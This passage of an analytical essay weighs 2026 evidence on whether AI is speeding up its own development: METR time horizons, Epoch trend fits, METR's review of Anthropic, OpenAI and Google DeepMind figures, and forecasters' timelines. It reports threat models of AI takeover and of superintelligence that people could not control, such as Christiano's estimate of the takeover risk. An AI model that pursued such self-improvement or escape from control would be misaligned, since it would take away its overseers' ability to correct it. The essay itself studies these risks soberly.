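The test used two unpublished research papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model has shifted. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 was given each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and separate computing resources for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would any other submission.

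The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, which mean "reject" and "strong reject", but the engineering went well. The agents repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and reviewed the literature, almost entirely without help. Most of the study's collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

The agents' judgement was much worse. They started with ideas similar to the original authors', tested them on small or artificial datasets, and gave up on them too soon. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both spent less than half of their credit. In fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewing tool never recommended accepting a draft, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. The final papers exceeded the conference's length limit.

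The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kapoor and Narayanan, who argue that AI is a normal technology, were on the team. But the agents' own reviewer found many of the same faults, so bias probably doesn't explain much of the result. The small sample is a bigger limitation than bias. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and OpenAI's agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They planned further runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Even those models are no longer the newest, so a result from August 2026 could already be out of date.

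It is also unclear how much AI development needs this sort of judgement. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much progress at the leading companies comes from open-ended research and how much from raising well-defined scores. If most of it comes from raising scores, as Patel's argument suggests, an agent could fail this test and still speed AI up a great deal. Kirgis and colleagues also point out that a reliable AI reviewer could provide a score for training better researchers. The reviewers in the study rejected bad papers, but there were no good papers to compare, so nobody could tell whether they were recognising quality or rejecting nearly everything.

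### Keeping the model or training a new one

Zhang and colleagues took the agent that had evolved around Claude 3.5 Sonnet and put other language models inside it, without any further search. These are the SWE-bench scores:

| Language model | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The newer Claude model scored no higher than the older one in the original agent, but it scored 9.5 points higher in the evolved one. So improvements to the surrounding software can still help after a change of model, and a better model may benefit more from them. The same software raised o3-mini's score by only ten points. This suggests that a fixed model will eventually limit how far the loop can improve, as Zhang and colleagues also expect. Switching to the newer Claude model raised the score immediately,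 but that model came from Anthropic rather than the loop.

In principle, the Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite the program that trains its own model. Zhang and colleagues left this for later because training such a model takes so much computing, but the large companies have enough. Kirgis and colleagues note that in July 2026 OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of another model, Luna, and had saved its researchers several weeks. This resembles Good's chain of machines more closely than anything Eurisko did, but Luna was the smaller model, and people were still involved. According to Der Spiegel (2026), Anthropic wrote that summer that recursive self-improvement had not yet been achieved but could come "before most institutions are prepared".

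These programs fit Ord's contrast between fast and slow loops. On average, Karpathy's agent ran an experiment every four minutes and the Darwin Gödel Machine produced a new agent every four hours, while training a leading model can take months. None of these programs came close to getting far above human level through the fast loops alone.

A direct test of whether the slower loop can sustain itself would need at least three models. The first would build the second without human help, and the second would build the third in the same way. If the third improved on the second by at least as much as the second had improved on the first, that would be evidence that the gains weren't shrinking. The computing budget would have to stay the same, because otherwise the extra computing power might account for the improvement.

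## Do recent models show jumps, or steps that come faster?

Without a test of that kind, the best evidence comes from the record of released models and, since autumn 2026, from their developers' internal data. On the switch-on reading, one model should be far more capable than any before it. If AI is speeding up its own development, the steps between models could be ordinary in size but should come faster.

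### Measuring models in working hours

The most widely used record is METR's list of time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

1. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, do each task as quickly as they can. METR averages the times of those who succeed.
2. A model attempts every task six times.
3. METR fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and reads off the length at which it passes 50%.

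A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds, on average, at about half of the tasks that take people two hours. It usually works several times faster than a person on the tasks it can do. Its chance of success varies from task to task, even among tasks of similar length. On tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Most of the tasks involve programming, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people whose times were used were new to each task, as a new employee would be.

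METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives new estimates for several models on a larger set of tasks. These four led the field, or came close to it, in 2025:

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 |

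Each model's time horizon is 1.5 to 2 times as long as the previous model's. The uncertainty intervals are wide enough to hide a moderate jump, but not a hundredfold one. Two companies took turns in the lead, and over the following year METR measured more than a dozen other models, including some from Google, xAI and Chinese developers.

Claude Opus 4.6 came less than three months after Opus 4.5. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts its horizon at about 14 hours, which is slightly above the trend but well within the margin of error. The gain over Opus 4.5 was about four months of progress at METR's fastest estimate of the pace. At an 80% success rate, Opus 4.6 could do only one-hour tasks.

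In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues extended the record with much harder tasks. They found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. That is 27 times the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet twenty months earlier.

The new doubling time of about 110 days is very fast, but it may not be an acceleration. METR's earlier estimates were 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. Switching to the larger set of tasks had already moved the estimate for models since 2024 from 109 days to 89, so a difference of twenty days means little. On this measure, the pace seems to have picked up around 2024 and stayed roughly the same since.

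ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in those human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's data are therefore better evidence about the pace of progress than about what any one model can do.

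### The change of pace in 2024

Epoch AI looked for an acceleration more directly in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). Its researchers fitted eight curves to each of four measures of AI ability and checked which curve best predicted how later models performed. One was a hyperbola, which has a finite-time singularity. They also repeated the test in a way that prevents frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

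Three of the measures showed a clear acceleration: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. The best fit across all three was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning, or "thinking", models. The reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the ordinary ones.

That jump is the closest thing to a sudden break in the recent record, but it appears across a whole class of reasoning models, which several companies built. People also built the next ones. Epoch AI can't isolate the cause, because developers began using more computing power for each answer and much more reinforcement learning at around the same time. Several other accelerating curves fitted any single measure nearly as well, so the data don't rule out a hyperbola.

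The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers now train for. This may be why, though the data covered only about a year before reasoning models. The three measures that did accelerate are mostly about mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. The faster progress may be limited to the skills developers were working on, as one would expect from Christiano's account of steady improvement.

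### Six months of progress in two

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. The company keeps its own version of the Epoch index, called AECI, which includes internal tests. Mythos scored about 161 on it and Opus 4.6 about 153. Anthropic's models had been gaining 15 to 16 points a year, and at that rate the increase would have taken about six months instead of two.

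In Anthropic's figures, the slope of the faster trend is 1.9 times the old one if the trend begins with Opus 4.5 and 4.3 times if it begins with Opus 4.6. The higher figure would mean about eight and a half months of progress at the old rate in those two months. But that figure depends almost entirely on one model, and Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos, was back on the old trend.

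Mythos was therefore four to six and a half months ahead of schedule. A first-version jump would be much larger. If a company had gone straight from GPT-4, whose time horizon was under four minutes, to a system that could do projects taking a skilled person a year, or about 2,000 working hours, the time horizon would have doubled 15 times. That is about eight years of progress at the average pace of 2019 to 2025, or 15 to 24 times as far ahead as Mythos was. A first version that reached superintelligence from nothing would have to make an even larger jump, because GPT-4 was itself the product of several earlier versions, and a system that can do a skilled person's year of work isn't yet superhuman.

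Todd lists several possible explanations for Mythos's apparent jump. It cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times as large, and a company can't keep increasing the size of its models at that rate. Anthropic had also been behind its rivals on the Epoch index and may have been catching up. When outsiders converted the Mythos score to the public index, which includes other companies' models, it fell roughly on the trend, so the jump may have been unusual only for Anthropic.

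AI could also have produced the gain, but Anthropic interviewed the people involved and credited the advances it could identify to human research, with little help from AI. It withheld the details, so outsiders cannot check this. If Anthropic is right, people produced the largest recent step at any leading company, so that step provides little evidence about whether AI can improve itself.

METR could not determine from its task set how large the step was. When it added an early version of Mythos to its list in May, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable because it had too few tasks that long. It would have had the same problem measuring any much larger jump that year, which is a good reason not to rely on one measure.

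### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff investigated whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on the investigation, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR while preparing to sell shares to the public. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models.

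METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The public evidence for this is mainly Anthropic's AECI scores. Since October 2025 they had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from METR of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1, which is hardly a speed-up, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the rise, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

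METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%. It thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes METR's figures to mean that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI.

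METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could help competitors move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can therefore debate the slope of the AECI line, but they can't check why METR thinks AI is responsible for most of it, which is the claim that bears on self-improvement.

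### A line drawn at two

Under its safety policy, Anthropic crosses a warning threshold if progress reaches twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August, Anthropic stated in a public document that AI was not yet speeding up its research "by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two, and that the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

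METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In the documents for its share sale, Anthropic said only that it might cross it "imminently".

This threshold is quite different from the one in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile. Nothing in particular happens when a company goes from just under twice its old pace to just over, and it could double its pace while k for its AI alone was still well below 1. Anthropic's threshold is useful because people can tell, at least roughly, when the company has reached it, which nobody can yet do for k.

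### Other ways to read the same graph

The speed-up at Anthropic might have nothing to do with AI doing research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration, the leading models should now be improving at four times the original pace. Instead, each company appears to have sped up once. Anthropic may just have got its gains from large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI.

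This is probably the best alternative explanation, and it fits METR's view that the acceleration began for reasons other than AI. METR thinks the causes have changed since then, but its reasons for thinking so are redacted. Later data could help to decide between the two explanations. Anthropic's line should stay straight at the new slope, as OpenAI's did, if the company is benefiting from a late but limited gain, but it should keep getting steeper if each model is making the next one easier to build.

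Whether the graph shows a change of slope or just one big step also matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that one could argue from public models alone for a single step at Mythos and no other change. Anthropic's unreleased models make that hard to believe, because they continue along the steeper line. Adding them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

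dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. Two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones, and dprkay takes them to be different stages of the same models. The gaps between them are only 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the new rate. If that is right, the steps look smaller the closer one gets to them. What the public sees as a leap between two releases may be a series of small gains inside the company.

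The graph doesn't show why the line is steeper. The dates when models appeared don't measure how long each generation took to develop, so Anthropic could be going through the loop faster or gaining more each time.

### How much faster would the researchers have to be?

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the productivity of researchers. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the investigation, estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026):

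1. A model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the efficiency of the methods. If computing power grows only at its old rate, the methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers and computers for experiments. If the two are equally important, a ninefold increase in research labour produces only a threefold increase in discoveries. So labour has to rise by a factor of four to nine.
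3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, the necessary increase might be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models make them about twelve times as productive, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the rough calculation. But a match between a rough calculation and an informal survey isn't strong evidence. In a controlled trial that METR ran in early 2025, programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR (2026) thinks programmers have probably become faster with AI since then, but its later data are too unreliable to show by how much, partly because some people now run several agents at once and can't say how long each task took. METR (2026) also gave little weight to a February survey by Anthropic because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

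In April, staff had estimated a fourfold gain from Mythos. Todd cites a much lower estimate of 1.6 times from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. A gain of that size would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. If staff overestimated by the same proportion in the autumn, the twelvefold gain they estimated then was really about fivefold. That is within Cotra's range of four to nine, but it would fall below the range after allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find.

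Records of work done are less subjective than surveys. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, if the new code is as good as the old and no more verbose. This is Kwa's personal opinion, and some colleagues at METR disagree. The assumption about quality is the weak point, because AI makes it easy to write a lot of unnecessary code.

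The share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude grew faster still, to 26% by August. But if AI had taken over 26% of the old workload and had not helped with the rest, the whole workload would get done only about 1.35 times as fast. A tenfold gain would have to come mostly from AI speeding up the work that people still direct, or from AI doing worthwhile research that nobody would otherwise have had time for, and the 26% figure measures neither.

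### OpenAI's three-hour tasks

OpenAI measured success at individual tasks instead of overall progress. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026, it estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher was using AI worth $2,400 a day at list prices.

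Doubling the success rate in seven months is a large improvement, but the figure depends on which tasks researchers give the agents. It understates the progress if researchers give better agents harder work, and overstates it if they have learned to avoid tasks that agents usually fail. An agent that fails at about half of its three-hour tasks still needs somebody to find the failures, so OpenAI was well short of having a system that could continue the work alone.

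These results look surprisingly poor beside METR's. Public models have a 50% chance of success on METR's new tasks at lengths of up to 27 hours, while OpenAI's agents succeeded slightly less than half the time on tasks of two to four hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a larger gap at 80% success, where METR time horizons estimated from the Epoch index are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internally measured horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

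Part of the gap comes from how METR times its tasks. It times people who are new to the task, whereas a researcher at OpenAI already knows the company's code. A job that takes that researcher three hours might take a newcomer a day or two. METR's tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria for success. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when an automatic check scores it.

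This matters for the staged view because benchmark scores can rise steeply while gains at work are much more modest. The same gap weakens any claim, based only on a system's time horizon, that the system has crossed the threshold for independent research.

### Choosing the next experiment

The agents that spent six days writing conference papers ran experiments well but chose them badly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the choice of experiments separately. The model being tested designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while the same coding agent carried out the work in every case. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, from a pool of 24 recruited experts. The efficiency of the leading models had been doubling about every three months since December 2025.

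If this holds up in real laboratories, it matters more than another gain in programming. One of the main reasons a software explosion might stall is a shortage of computing power for experiments, and a model that gets twice as much out of each experiment partly makes up for that shortage. But eight tasks is a small sample, and a laboratory's research involves choosing problems as well as investigating them.

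The models showed weaker judgement in METR's November tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In TasteVal, an experiment eventually shows whether the choice was good, whereas METR's staff had to decide for themselves whether a proposed test was worth having. Models may have become good at working towards a fixed goal before they became good at setting one. However, Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so this weakness may not last.

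Judgement, like programming, has improved from model to model. TasteVal's efficiency figures rise over most of a year, and no single model suddenly acquires the ability to do research.

### A steady line at Google DeepMind

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). AI was writing most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

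In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in the loose sense of the term, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (reported in The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

Both statements can be true. As Naam has argued, progress may need better AI just to keep its present pace. AI would then be a major factor in the gains without speeding up progress. Things may also have changed between October and late November, or an executive may have been more enthusiastic in an interview than the company's researchers were in a technical report.

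The differences between companies have similar explanations. Anthropic's figure compares two slopes, OpenAI's is a success rate on chosen tasks, and Google DeepMind's share of code changes measures how often a person was involved. A company could do well on one measure and poorly on another. The companies also started from different points. OpenAI changed pace in 2024, so comparing it with its own recent past would show less acceleration than the same comparison at Anthropic, even if the two companies were now equally fast.

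The uncertainty in each measurement may matter as much as any real difference. METR analysed Anthropic's scores in different ways and got speed-ups ranging from 1.1 to 2.9. At the low end of that range, Anthropic could reasonably have reported no significant speed-up, as Google DeepMind did.

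## What do forecasters expect now, and why do they differ?

METR published its findings on Anthropic on 5 November 2026, and later that month several prominent forecasters either brought their dates forward or explained why they wouldn't. Their dates are hard to compare because they are often for different events. An AI that can do all of AI research may not be able to do everything else better than human experts, and even an AI that could do both might not replace most workers for years. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) adds other events, such as the point after which people can no longer change the outcome. Most forecasts of early dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

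### If the acceleration compounds

Ajeya Cotra's forecast starts from her estimate that Anthropic's researchers need to be working about ten times as fast as before to double the pace of progress, which she compares to getting ten days for every day that passes outside. Better AI should speed up their research further, which should produce better AI. If this compounds, she writes, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year".

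Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the compounding. A "year of progress" here means the amount AI improved in a year before the speed-up. That much progress now takes six months. Suppose superintelligence is six years of progress away, roughly the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

- If the pace stays at twice the old one, superintelligence takes three years.
- If the pace doubles after every two years of progress, the three pairs of years take 12, 6 and 3 months, or 21 months in all.
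- If the pace doubles after every single year of progress, the whole journey takes just under 12 months.

Anthropic's recent record looks most like the middle case, because its pace roughly doubled while its models gained about two years of progress. But METR thinks AI contributed less when the speed-up began, so AI's effect may have grown faster than one would infer from the total. Nobody knows whether six years is the right distance.

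Cotra has several reservations. She hadn't seen the unredacted METR report, and she says researchers' actual speed-up could be substantially more or less than tenfold. For the speed-up to compound, AI's help must also grow faster than the easy ideas run out, which is the earlier question about returns to research.

### The AI Futures Project's return to 2027

The AI Futures Project now makes the boldest detailed forecast. Lifland and colleagues all expect a superhuman AI researcher, the second in their sequence of stages, in 2027. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%.

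This change was sudden. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) had moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder, the preceding milestone, from late 2029 to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly changed. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the three, then gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

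In November they estimated the new date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in models' ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit to research from each point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
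| Assume that software progress alone can keep accelerating | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement is less convincing than it looks, because most of these methods use evidence from one company, Anthropic. If METR has overestimated AI's contribution there, several of the dates will be too early.

The February date is probably the least reliable. Before the METR report, even Kokotajlo's version of the full model gave less than a 4% chance that by November AI would be speeding up progress as much as it apparently was. Using only the few runs that match this speed-up makes the model agree with the new evidence, but it doesn't explain why the model was wrong, and the forecasters say they haven't reached strong conclusions about that. When they also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May, the date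 moved later.

The method based on choosing experiments is conservative in that it doesn't assume any further acceleration from automation, and it still gives 2027. That date depends most on the assumption that the recent faster trend will last.

The gap between their two events is short because they expect a superhuman AI researcher to produce the broader system quickly. METR's report is not evidence for this separate assumption.

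### Has Christiano given up gradual change?

Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, said in an interview that the chance of superintelligence within a year is "maybe a 1/3" if development doesn't slow (Patel, 2026). He described superintelligence as AI that is much better than people at almost everything and that people would have little chance of controlling. He thinks the risk of an AI takeover within a year is closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go at full speed.

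Paul Christiano describes AI developing in stages, so his account doesn't require a first version that does everything. In the passages Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano's main short-term worry is that AI is automating more and more of its own development, which could rapidly increase the amount and quality of research labour. Mowshowitz thinks that, apart from the timing, this is remarkably close to the world Christiano might have described in 2016.

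But the timing matters a lot to his 2018 argument that weaker AI would transform the world first. If output grows at the usual 3% a year, it will be only about 13% higher in late 2027 than four years earlier. If superintelligence arrived then and quickly transformed the economy, the takeoff would fail his economic test for a slow one. It would pass only if the economy first took about four years to double, which seems unlikely with an AI that could overthrow a government.

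Christiano still thinks a slightly worse AI will come first, but in this scenario people no longer have years to get used to it. He now sees "very little chance" of a transition that looks smooth. He had already told Scott Alexander that a fast takeoff had about a one-in-three chance, so this isn't a complete reversal. But the new figure covers a single year, and a fast takeoff could also come later, so his overall estimate has presumably risen.

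### What AI research has in common with mathematics

At the start of 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would probably have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he predicts AIs as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly a couple of months. He expects AIs at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and thinks 2027 is plausible.

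Patel changed his mind largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. Models could barely solve school competition problems in 2024, but in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful new questions. Patel replies that AI solved the prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it even less than mathematics does, because mathematicians want to understand things, whereas an AI company mainly wants to know which method trains a better model.

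Patel gives the transformer as an example. Researchers already knew about attention, its central mechanism, before the 2017 transformer paper, and Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier. An AI that patiently combined known ideas might find many such missed opportunities.

The comparison is imperfect because trying out a training method takes computing time as well as the thought that a proof requires, and a method that works on a small model may not work on a large one. An AI company therefore can't test ideas as freely as a mathematician can, however long its AI can keep working on a problem.

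Patel also cites OpenAI's figures on its researchers' use of AI. Usage among the heaviest 10% of users rose from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 a day during the summer. This shows how useful researchers expect AI to be, but it measures research inputs, not output.

Patel's forecast depends most on what happens after AI research is automated. In his reply to his critics, he says he has argued for a year and a half that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. He still thinks so, but he expects automated researchers to solve the problem and progress in every other field to follow.

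### Research without people by 2028

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a more limited forecast in May 2026. In *Automating AI Research*, he gave a chance of 60% or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor with no human involvement. He didn't expect this in 2026, but thought someone might demonstrate it with a smaller model within a year or two. Building one successor would be a single step in the chain of machines Good described, and Clark's forecast doesn't cover how many more steps would follow or how quickly.

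Clark argues that AI research is mostly methodical engineering. Researchers make a system larger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat. Ideas as important as the transformer are very rare, and he thinks AI could keep improving itself without them, though more slowly.

The benchmarks he collected support what he says about the engineering. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to speed up a program that trains a small language model. The average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. In another test, agents train small models to do better on benchmarks. The best agents scored 25–28%, compared with 51% for versions trained by human researchers.

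His evidence for creativity was much weaker. For example, a team of mathematicians had tried an AI on about 700 open problems and got 13 solutions, one of which they considered interesting. The Millennium Prize result has since strengthened this part of his case. His estimate doesn't depend on METR's report, which came out six months later.

OpenAI has a similar target date. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it said it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but it gave no probability of success. It also said it had met its September 2026 deadline for an "automated research intern", which was its own assessment. The automated researcher will be harder to build because it has to notice most of its own failures.

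### Sooner, or more explosive?

Tom Davidson separates two conclusions that people have drawn from the METR report: that AI will soon do all of AI research, and that progress will then keep accelerating to superintelligence. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he changed his mind a lot about the first but only moderately about the second.

The second depends on a loop in which better models provide more research labour, that labour produces more research despite limited computing power, and that research produces better models. Davidson thinks the first link is much stronger than he used to believe, but the second link is only slightly stronger.

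Anthropic's pace doubled without faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against the idea that extra labour is almost useless without more chips. But a shortage of computing power could still limit the speed-up to several times today's pace. He says the evidence "could still go either way" and is less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project is.

Even a limit like that wouldn't leave much time. If progress never exceeded five times the old pace, six years' worth could still happen in a little over 14 months. This is one reason forecasters can disagree about an explosion and still worry about the same few years.

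Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%". If developers do nothing to slow down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He considers superintelligence in 2027 a real possibility but thinks some people have wrongly started to expect it. Small differences in acceleration can move the date a lot, as in the three schedules above.

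Mowshowitz is also impatient with people who changed their minds only after METR's report. He notes that six weeks before it, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. His criticism is fair, but waiting for an outside investigation makes sense when the company making the estimate is about to sell shares.

### The case for a longer wait

Karthik Tadepalli endorsed METR's findings but later became less comfortable with the conclusions people drew from them. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that the report is evidence only about automating AI research. An AI that excels at AI research might still need data from medicine, business or engineering before it could surpass experts in those fields, and more researchers in a data centre might not collect that data any faster.

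He also doubts that AI accounts for most of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but didn't publicly rule it out for experiments. If computing power for experiments had grown at twice its usual rate, overall progress would have been about 1.24 times as fast without any more help from AI. Tadepalli thinks such growth is very likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computers. METR may have considered this in the redacted material.

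His other argument is about the speed-ups that Anthropic's staff report. In an earlier article, he assumed that AI made each researcher seven times as fast. He now calculates that if this were true, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than lose its best models, and he suspects the researchers would disagree with that.

OpenAI has asked its own researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies researchers work about 1.3 times as fast, but overall progress is only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. He thinks the true figure is somewhat higher.

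GPT-5.2 was already useful, so the survey answers leave out whatever it had contributed. But it dates from 2025, and the disputed acceleration has mostly happened since then. The survey is therefore good evidence against a very large recent gain at OpenAI, and weaker evidence about Anthropic.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives 2040 as his median date for full automation, one of the most distant dates among serious forecasts. He still sees a 10–20% chance that within three years AI will improve itself explosively using a roughly fixed supply of computers and outside data. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%.

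These two parts of Erdil's forecast are compatible. A software explosion could bring full automation very soon, but he thinks it much more likely that there won't be one and that AI will need more chips, more data and more time to learn the world's various jobs. He thinks the fast route is possible, but that the evidence isn't strong enough to expect software improvements to continue over many factors of ten.

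Kokotajlo thinks that current weaknesses, such as models' need for huge amounts of data, will "melt away" once AI does all the research. Much of the gap between the 2027 and 2040 forecasts comes from different assumptions about whether this will happen. Kokotajlo and Patel treat these weaknesses as research problems that enough automated researchers can solve. If solving them takes experience of the outside world or much larger computers, millions more researchers will help much less.

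Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online game store, and robots will fold laundry at about human speed, so he isn't forecasting slow progress in the ordinary sense. In 2025, he and Tamay Besiroglu appeared on the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. If the AGI they had in mind is about the same as full automation, his date is now roughly 15 years earlier than it was then.

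### What past errors show

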